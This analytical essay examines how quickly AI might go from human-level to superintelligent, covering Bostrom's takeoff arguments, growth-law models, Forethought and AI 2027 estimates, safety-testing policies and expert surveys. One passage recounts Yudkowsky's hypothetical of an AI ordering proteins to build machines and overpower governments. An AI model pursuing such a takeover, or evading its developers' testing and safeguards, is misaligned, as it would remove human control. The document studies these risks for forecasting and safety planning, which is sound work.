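In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has a specialised part and a general reasoning part, and uses whichever gives the better answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the specialised part always scores 40, while the general part starts at 10 and gains 10 points a year. The system's score stays at 40 for three years and then rises by 10 points a year. Observers would be surprised by the rise, but they would see a leap only if the general part were already improving very fast.

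Fodor's main complaint in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) is that Bostrom's reasons for a fast takeoff are circular, because they make it plausible only if some crucial part is already improving very fast. Fodor also finds it grossly implausible that a single insight would be enough, because human intelligence has many sides and AI research has progressed steadily. One commenter replied that AI progress had often come in jumps.

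Bostrom's clearest example is a machine that understands what it reads as well as a ten-year-old but reads at the speed of a computer. It thinks much faster than an adult and remembers much more, but knows much less, so at first it may be about as capable as a person overall. Within weeks it reads everything in the Library of Congress and becomes at least weakly superintelligent. This machine is a special case of the learner Sutskever imagined, which is eager but knows little.

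In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one member asked why a human-level AI would not already have read most of the internet when it was a worse AI learning to read. The same member thought that developers who could improve an AI by adding cheap hardware would have done so long before it reached human level. These reserves of text and hardware are large only if AI appears "fully formed at human-level" with none of them used.

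Another member replied that this makes the early system more impressive, because an AI that reaches human quality of thought after using all these advantages will immediately surpass people. That is right if quality of thought is the last ability the system gains. But if the system reached human level because of its vast reading, that reading gives it no further advantage.

Language models read trillions of words in pretraining, so by the time one reaches human level at most tasks, it will already have gained nearly all it can from reading. Bostrom's example still applies to systems that learn without human text, such as Silver's planned superlearner, because they would have all of that text left to read.

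### What different growth laws imply

In an invented model, C is an AI's ability to do AI research, where 1 is the combined ability of all the human researchers working on it. The number of years C takes to reach 10 depends on where it starts and how fast it grows.

| Growth in C per year | Start at 0.1 | Start at 1 | Start at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + C | 2.3 years | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |
| C² | 9.9 years | 0.9 years | 0.1 years |
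| C × (1 + C) | 2.3 years | 0.6 years | 0.09 years |
| 1 | 9.9 years | 9 years | 5 years |

In the top row, the humans contribute 1 and the AI contributes C, while recalcitrance stays constant. The time needed to reach 10 is ln(11 ÷ (1 + C₀)), where C₀ is the starting value of C. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives a more general form of this law, (αI + β)/k, where I is the system's intelligence, α measures how much that intelligence contributes, β is the work of outside researchers and k is the constant recalcitrance. Growth is exponential, but the starting point makes only a moderate difference. An AI that starts at a fiftieth of another's ability reaches 10 less than two years after it, because the human researchers keep improving it while its own contribution is small.

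The C² law assumes that the AI does all the work and that improvements get easier in proportion to its ability. C then becomes infinite after 1/C₀ years, which is ten years if C starts at 0.1, one year if it starts at 1, and about ten weeks if it starts at 5. The law must fail before then, because nothing real becomes infinite, but while it holds, the starting level determines the date of takeoff almost exactly.

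This dependence is so extreme partly because the human researchers are left out. The third row still assumes that improvements get easier but lets the researchers help, and a weak start then adds about two years instead of nearly ten. Bostrom used this version. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2022), reports that in Bostrom's model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by about 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. These figures follow from C × (1 + C) if the AI starts exactly at the crossover and people alone would have doubled its ability every 18 months. Bostrom's 18 months therefore depends on where the AI starts. Under the same law, an AI that starts at a tenth of the crossover level takes about 62 months to approach infinity, and one that starts at five times that level takes less than five months.

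In the bottom row, recalcitrance rises as fast as the research effort does. Benthall points out that growth is then linear, with no explosion, however capable the AI becomes. He thinks this could easily happen if a system makes the easiest improvements first. Under this law, starting with a more capable AI saves years only because it has less improvement left to make.

Benthall also argues that a system has little room to improve its own predictions, because its calculations can't be better than perfect or faster than its hardware allows, and it needs new data from the world to learn more. These limits are real, but a program that starts far below them, for example because it uses its data badly, could improve enormously before it came near them.

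### Where recent models start

Newer models of takeoff usually state their starting point as a number. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) starts takeoff when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends it at 100 percent. The crucial parameter is how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) developers need to train the 100 percent system than the 20 percent one. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much.

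The size of that gap largely determines whether anyone sees the intermediate stages. If each new model used ten times the effective compute of the last, a gap of 10,000 would take four models to cross, so developers could study three intermediate ones. If the gap were only ten, a single training run could cross it, and the first AI able to do every task would come directly after one that could do a fifth of them.

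In 2025, the research organisation Forethought published two studies of what would happen if AI improved its own software without more chips. Daniel Eth and Davidson start with a system that can do all of AI research and development, so the crossover has already happened. They focus on a parameter called *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. If every doubling of quality also doubles the AI's research effort, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below.

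Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate *r* at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before, while at 0.4 it takes nearly three times as long as the one before. They also estimate that automating the research would immediately make software progress about 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. This initial speed-up is their measure of starting capability. A speed-up of 8 is equivalent to starting at 7 in the 1 + C model, where the AI would reach 10 in about four months. A speed-up of 2 is equivalent to starting at 1, and reaching 10 would then take 1.7 years.

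*AI 2027* begins its takeoff with a "superhuman coder", a system that does the programming part of AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and in many copies. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimated that this would make AI research five times as fast. They estimated that two later milestones, a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligent one, would make it 25 and 250 times as fast. The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo and others published at the end of 2025, uses a similar starting point, an AI that could replace a developer's entire programming staff.

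In *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model, the AI is superhuman at programming before it is general, as in the argument about waiting for the weakest skill. Faster programming can speed up research only up to a limit. If programming took up 80 percent of researchers' time and AI reduced it to nothing, research would become five times as fast, because the other 20 percent would take as long as before. A larger gain would require the system to choose experiments and judge results as well, which the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly. Faster programming could still help with these tasks indirectly if researchers changed how they worked, for instance by testing many ideas instead of arguing over which one to test.

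### Is the growth believable?

Thorstad is willing to suppose that AI will come close to human intelligence, but he disputes what Good, Chalmers and Bostrom expect to happen afterwards. He argues that the claim that intelligence will then grow by several orders of magnitude is extraordinary and needs much better evidence than anyone has offered.

He argues that good ideas become harder to find. Adjusted for inflation, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014 only because the research effort behind them grew 18-fold. Bostrom had cited the steady doubling of computing capacity as an example of progress under roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvements were getting easier. If the effort grew 18-fold, improvements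 were getting harder, and the C² law loses its main historical support.

The best reply is that AI could supply the extra effort. Research grew 18-fold over 43 years, a period with between 21 and 22 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. An AI whose research output doubled whenever its chips did would easily exceed that rate. It would also have perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies as soon as its training ended.

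Thorstad would answer that doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't double research output. The number on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains. The disagreement is therefore over whether each doubling of resources raises an AI's research output by more than the next doubling requires. For chips, the next doubling would require an increase of about 14 percent. We have few measurements of how much research output rises with resources, and chess ratings are a poor guide to it, since a player with a slightly higher rating can win most games.

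Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If researchers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Factories, power stations and mines are hard to speed up, and any one of them could hold back the whole process.

Most of Thorstad's objections leave open how capable the first general AI would be. He says that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". If training produced a general AI five or ten times as good as people at research, and growth then slowed down, that would be consistent with everything he says. His objections count much more against prolonged growth to a system thousands of times as intelligent as people than against a first general AI that is already superhuman.

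### How long between versions?

Fodor thinks Bostrom should focus on how long an AI's makers would need to produce a more capable version, rather than on how quickly a finished AI might absorb a library. The next version would require new ideas, experiments and a good deal of tinkering to get many parts working together. Fodor also doubts that the makers would have spare hardware, because any promising system would already be running on nearly the best machines available.

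Someone who expects a sudden change could accept all of this. If versions take a year to make, and each is much better than the last, capability still jumps on the day each one finishes training. Slow research makes these jumps less frequent without making them smaller. To show that they would be small, Fodor would also need to argue, as Christiano does, that each version improves only a little on the last.

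Fodor adds that a superintelligence would need laboratories, factories, permits and lawyers before it could overpower governments, and that these would take time to acquire. One commenter answered with Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI emails a DNA sequence to a company that makes proteins to order and soon has machines that build smaller machines. Others doubted that such machines would survive among hostile microbes, or that an AI could gather materials at that scale unnoticed. This argument is about what an AI could do with its ability, so even if Fodor is right about the factories, the AI might be superhuman at everything it can do on a computer before it has them.

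### Machines already build machines

Many writers treat the moment when AI starts to improve AI as the start of something new. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who begin their feedback loop with an AI that has a "better-than-human capacity for AI design". Vinding replies that machines have long helped build better machines, often with abilities no person has. He cites the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of the chip maker Intel. Faster chips let Intel run better design software, which helps it design faster chips. This loop has run for decades, and Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger.

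If Vinding is right, self-improvement began with the first tools rather than at some special level of AI capability, and a better AI only increases the share of the work that machines do.

Intel always needed people to do part of the work, and their part was a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. If machines did all of the work, people would no longer limit the speed, so decades of experience with partial automation may be a poor guide to full automation. A system's weakest research skill could also matter more at the start than its strongest, because people would still have to do the work it couldn't.

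Vinding answers that even with a million times as many AI programmers, developers would soon run short of chips and electricity. In another essay on his site, he notes that many machines for producing and using energy already achieve 15 to 40 percent of the efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency could double at most a couple of times. These limits seem a strong argument against explosive growth in the whole economy. They are a weaker argument against a period of fast software progress on existing chips, which is the case Forethought studied.

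He also points out that AlphaZero's day of training, which people describe as going from nothing to superhuman, followed decades of work on hardware and years of work on algorithms. This is a fair account of where the ability came from, but most of that history is irrelevant to anyone waiting to test the finished system, because the ability still appeared within hours.

### What this means for safety testing

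Developers often use tests of one model to decide how carefully to handle the next. This works if the new model is only a little more capable than the old one. Under some of the growth laws above, it would stop working with very little warning.

Suppose a developer tests a model with capability C = 1 and then tests a new model every six months. If C grows at a rate of 1 + C per year, the next model will be at 2.3 and the one after that at 4.4. If the rate is C², the next model will be at 2.0, but C will become infinite just as the following test is due. Because 2.0 and 2.3 are so close, the testers would learn very little from the first new model about which growth law applied. They would learn more by measuring how much of the research the AI was doing and whether each improvement took less work than the last.

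A developer can also make the steps smaller by pausing to test a model several times during training, or by increasing computing power less with each new run. Testing before release may be too late if the company already uses the model in its own research, where a superhuman researcher would have its largest effect. Bostrom notes that outsiders could intervene in a fast takeoff only before it began, if they believed a project was close to succeeding.

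The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a policy can depend on the size of the steps. A model that reaches the framework's "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For AI that improves itself, "High" means the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical" means a superhuman research scientist, or progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months.

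If models pass through "High" on the way to "Critical", OpenAI has time to prepare the stricter safeguards. But if one training run went from below "High" to "Critical", the model would need safeguards during its development that its developers had no reason to set up before they tested it. Several months of faster progress would also come too late as a warning under the C² law, because a system that started at 5 would pass 10 in about five weeks. To prepare for this possibility, a developer would have to put safeguards in place before the next run begins, based on the most capable model that run might plausibly produce.

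## What do forecasts assume about the step from human-level to superhuman AI?

In several surveys since 2012, AI researchers have estimated how long AI would take to go from roughly human level to far above it. Their answers depend a good deal on how each survey defines human level.

### Two years or thirty

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume that such AI would exist at some point. They then estimated how likely it was that AI that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within two years of that point, and within thirty. The table gives the median answers.

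| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Two conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All groups | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The combined figure of 75 percent is higher than the median in three of the four groups because people from the conferences on general AI sent in 42 percent of the replies. The most-cited researchers put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years at 50 percent.

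The chance that AI is already superintelligent when it first reaches human level can't be higher than the chance that it is superintelligent within two years. The two-year answers therefore imply that the median respondent gave the first possibility no more than 10 percent. These answers don't rule out a first system that is slightly better than the best humans at most professions, because the question was only about AI that greatly surpasses them.

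"Typical human" is a strange standard for professions. A typical human can't perform surgery, so Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical surgeon. One respondent objected that they could not say what a typical human was. Whether the standard is a typical human or a typical professional, AI that meets it still has to cross the upper half of the human range and go well beyond it to become superhuman. In chess, AI took decades to get from beginner to champion.

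People who found the question silly may not have answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then answered, too few to show what the others thought.

An earlier survey asked more directly about AI's progress through the human range. In 2009, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked 21 people at a conference on general AI when AI would have an even chance of reaching several levels of human ability. The answers were 2030 for passing the school exams of a nine-year-old, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. This small group of enthusiasts expected AI to take about 15 years to get from passing a nine-year-old's exams to doing Nobel-level research.

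### Earlier dates, but almost the same gap

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked a similar question. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it defined high-level machine intelligence as achieved "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It then asked how likely AI "vastly better than humans at all professions" would be within two years of that point, and within thirty. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the results with those from 2016 and 2022 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio reports new dates from that round, but no new answer about the gap between human-level and superhuman AI.

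| Survey | Participants | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Vastly better AI within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 10% | 60% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | – | – |

Only some participants received the question about the step from human-level to superhuman AI, including 282 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2023, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years closer. The probability given for superhuman AI within two years of that date stayed at 10 percent, so researchers seem to have hardly changed their minds about how soon superhuman AI would follow.

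The stable answer may also mean that people did not think very hard about the question. AI Impacts starts from a much later point than Müller and Bostrom do, when AI is already better than workers at every task. AI Impacts also counts AI as vastly better if it is either "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine that did a lawyer's job slightly better than a lawyer for a hundredth of the price would meet the criterion for that profession. We would expect both differences to raise the probability, but the overall median was 10 percent in both surveys. However, the surveys asked different people, and Müller and Bostrom's most-cited researchers gave a lower figure of 5 percent.

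In 2023, another 298 participants estimated the chance that high-level machine intelligence would make global technological progress dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast. Their median answers were 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. Both are higher than the first group's estimates for vastly better AI. The difference makes sense if AI that is better than workers at everything can speed up technology without first becoming much more capable.

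The median answer of 10 percent from 2016 means that half the respondents gave a chance of 10 percent or less. It doesn't measure how many AI researchers endorse the singularity hypothesis, so Thorstad reads too much into it by citing it in a footnote as a sign that a nontrivial minority do. The question also didn't specify how AI would become vastly better, so someone could give a high answer because they expected a very capable first system, without expecting any self-improvement.

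### How superhuman is "human-level"?

Forecasters use several other definitions of general AI, and some require far more than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, uses a demanding one, which requires the AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The forecasting site Metaculus has questions on "weakly general" AI and the "first general AI system". A weakly general AI has to pass a Turing test, solve language puzzles, do as well as a good student on the mathematics section of an American university entrance test, and learn an Atari game. A general AI system has to pass a longer and harder Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, solve programming problems, and average 90 percent on exam questions in dozens of subjects, including law, medicine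 and physics.

| Definition | Must it be better than people? |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | No. Many students could pass most of the tests. |
| Müller and Bostrom | No. It has to match a typical human in most professions. |
| Metaculus, first general system | Mainly in breadth, because hardly anyone knows so many subjects so well. |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Yes. It beats nine out of ten professionals in every desk job, though perhaps not the best. |
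| AI Impacts | Yes. It beats human workers at every task, and does the work more cheaply. |

Under the last two definitions, the first AI that qualifies surpasses every person overall, since nobody has mastered every profession. Whether it is also superhuman at each task depends on which humans it has to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes the top tenth of each profession. AI Impacts refers only to "human workers", which could mean average workers or the best ones.

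AI Impacts' definition therefore makes it almost a tautology that human-level AI will be superhuman when it arrives. This doesn't mean that any single model will suddenly surpass people. Developers might have spent twenty years building models that were better than workers at 80, 90 and then 99 percent of tasks, and AI would count as human-level only once a model was also better at the remaining 1 percent.

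Definitions also affect the forecasts. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in August 2028 and the first general system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, and the median expert gave 2050, assuming general AI arrives before 2100. Its superforecasters gave 2047. The panel's harder definition explains some of this difference, but not all of it. AI Impacts' definition is harder still because it includes physical work, yet its respondents, a different group who answered in 2024, gave 2042.

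AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* mentions a similar difficulty with a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence and many of the other questions. Surveys that use the same term may therefore not be measuring the same thing.

### From a date for general AI to a date for superintelligence

A forecast of superintelligence needs a date for general AI, an assumption about how capable general AI is when it arrives, and an estimate of how fast it improves afterwards. Superintelligence arrives at the same time as general AI if the first general AI is already superintelligent, but it could arrive decades later if the first general AI is only as good as a typical worker.

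Müller and Bostrom's figures show how much this matters. Their respondents put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence at 2040 and a 90 percent chance at 2075. Someone who assumed that such AI would be superintelligent at once would also put an even chance of superintelligence at 2040. But the respondents gave a 10 percent chance that it would take two years or less and a 75 percent chance that it would take thirty years or less. If we join these answers with straight lines, we can estimate the chance of superintelligence by 2070:

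- There is a 50 percent chance that human-level AI arrives by 2040. It then has at least thirty years to become superintelligent, which gives 0.50 × 0.75, or about 38 percent.
- There is a 34 percent chance that it arrives between 2040 and 2070. It then has less time, and the chance of superintelligence by 2070 averages about 40 percent, which gives 0.34 × 0.40, or about 14 percent.

The total is slightly over 50 percent. So the same forecast of human-level AI gives an even chance of superintelligence by 2040 or by around 2070, depending on what we assume happens when human-level AI first arrives. The calculation is rough because it treats a group's medians as one person's beliefs.

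Forecasters who model the gap in detail often expect it to be much shorter. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The coder is not yet a general AI, the starting point in the surveys, so the scenario's gap between general AI and superintelligence is even shorter.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about general AI and superintelligence separately. In the poll, general AI meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training, and 22.3 percent thought it already existed. Superintelligence meant AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts across many intellectual fields, and only 5.9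 percent thought it already existed.

These percentages amount to about 23 and six people, so at least 17 researchers thought that general AI had arrived without being superintelligent. We can't infer much about AI researchers in general from such a small poll. But it is unusual because some respondents thought they had already seen general AI, so they were describing existing systems as well as making predictions.

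### How reliable are the predictions?

Small differences in wording can change these forecasts by more than the gap between human-level and superhuman AI that they are supposed to measure. AI Impacts asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. In the December 2024 round, the date given a 50% chance was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, although the dates should be close because occupations consist of tasks. In 2023, the dates were 2047 and 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ so much. One possible reason is that the people asked about occupations first had to predict the automation of four particular jobs, such as surgeon, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

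Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey, participants who named the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of existing put it 17 years away. Those who instead estimated the chance that it would exist by certain years put the 50 percent point 34 years away. The gap between one survey's date for general AI and another's date for superintelligence may therefore reflect only a difference in wording.

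A survey's forecast also depends on how its organisers combine the answers. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people chose years in the distant future. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that producing AI Impacts' published curves involves judgement both in fitting a probability distribution to each person's answers and in merging those distributions.

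Participants' forecasts of general AI also fit poorly with their forecasts of particular tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the expected dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved by an average of only one year. Specific tasks are easier to picture, so the smaller change may better reflect how much participants had learned between the surveys.

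In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Many relied on little more than the forecaster's own judgement. The experts contradicted each other, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. Müller and Bostrom, citing later work by the same researchers, say forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead regardless of when people make them. AI researchers get little of the quick feedback that good judgement depends on, and the political experts Tetlock studied also did poorly at long-term forecasts.

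*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, finds that no forecasts of general AI have resolved yet, so nobody can check how accurate the forecasters are. Outsiders have not validated the most influential forecasting models either. Different definitions explain only some of the disagreement among forecasters, since people with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

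Definitions are easy to misread, even in the review itself. According to the review, AI Impacts' date for the automation of all occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts told survey participants to "think feasibility, not adoption". Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and human researchers checked and revised it.

Short-term forecasts are easier to check, and some recent ones look too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the length of task, on METR's scale, that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already within the range of the median predictions from experts and superforecasters, with more than seven months of the year left. It suggests the panel underestimated the speed of progress,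 but not that it misjudged the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

Sarma and colleagues recommend more conditional questions, about how a forecast would change under different circumstances. Neither Müller and Bostrom nor AI Impacts asked how capable the first general AI would be when its training ended. Researchers could ask, for example, how the first model to match a typical professional in every desk job would compare with the best professionals in each, and how its predecessor would have done. The answers would show who expects a high starting point and who expects fast improvement afterwards, whereas a single probability for the first two years combines the two.
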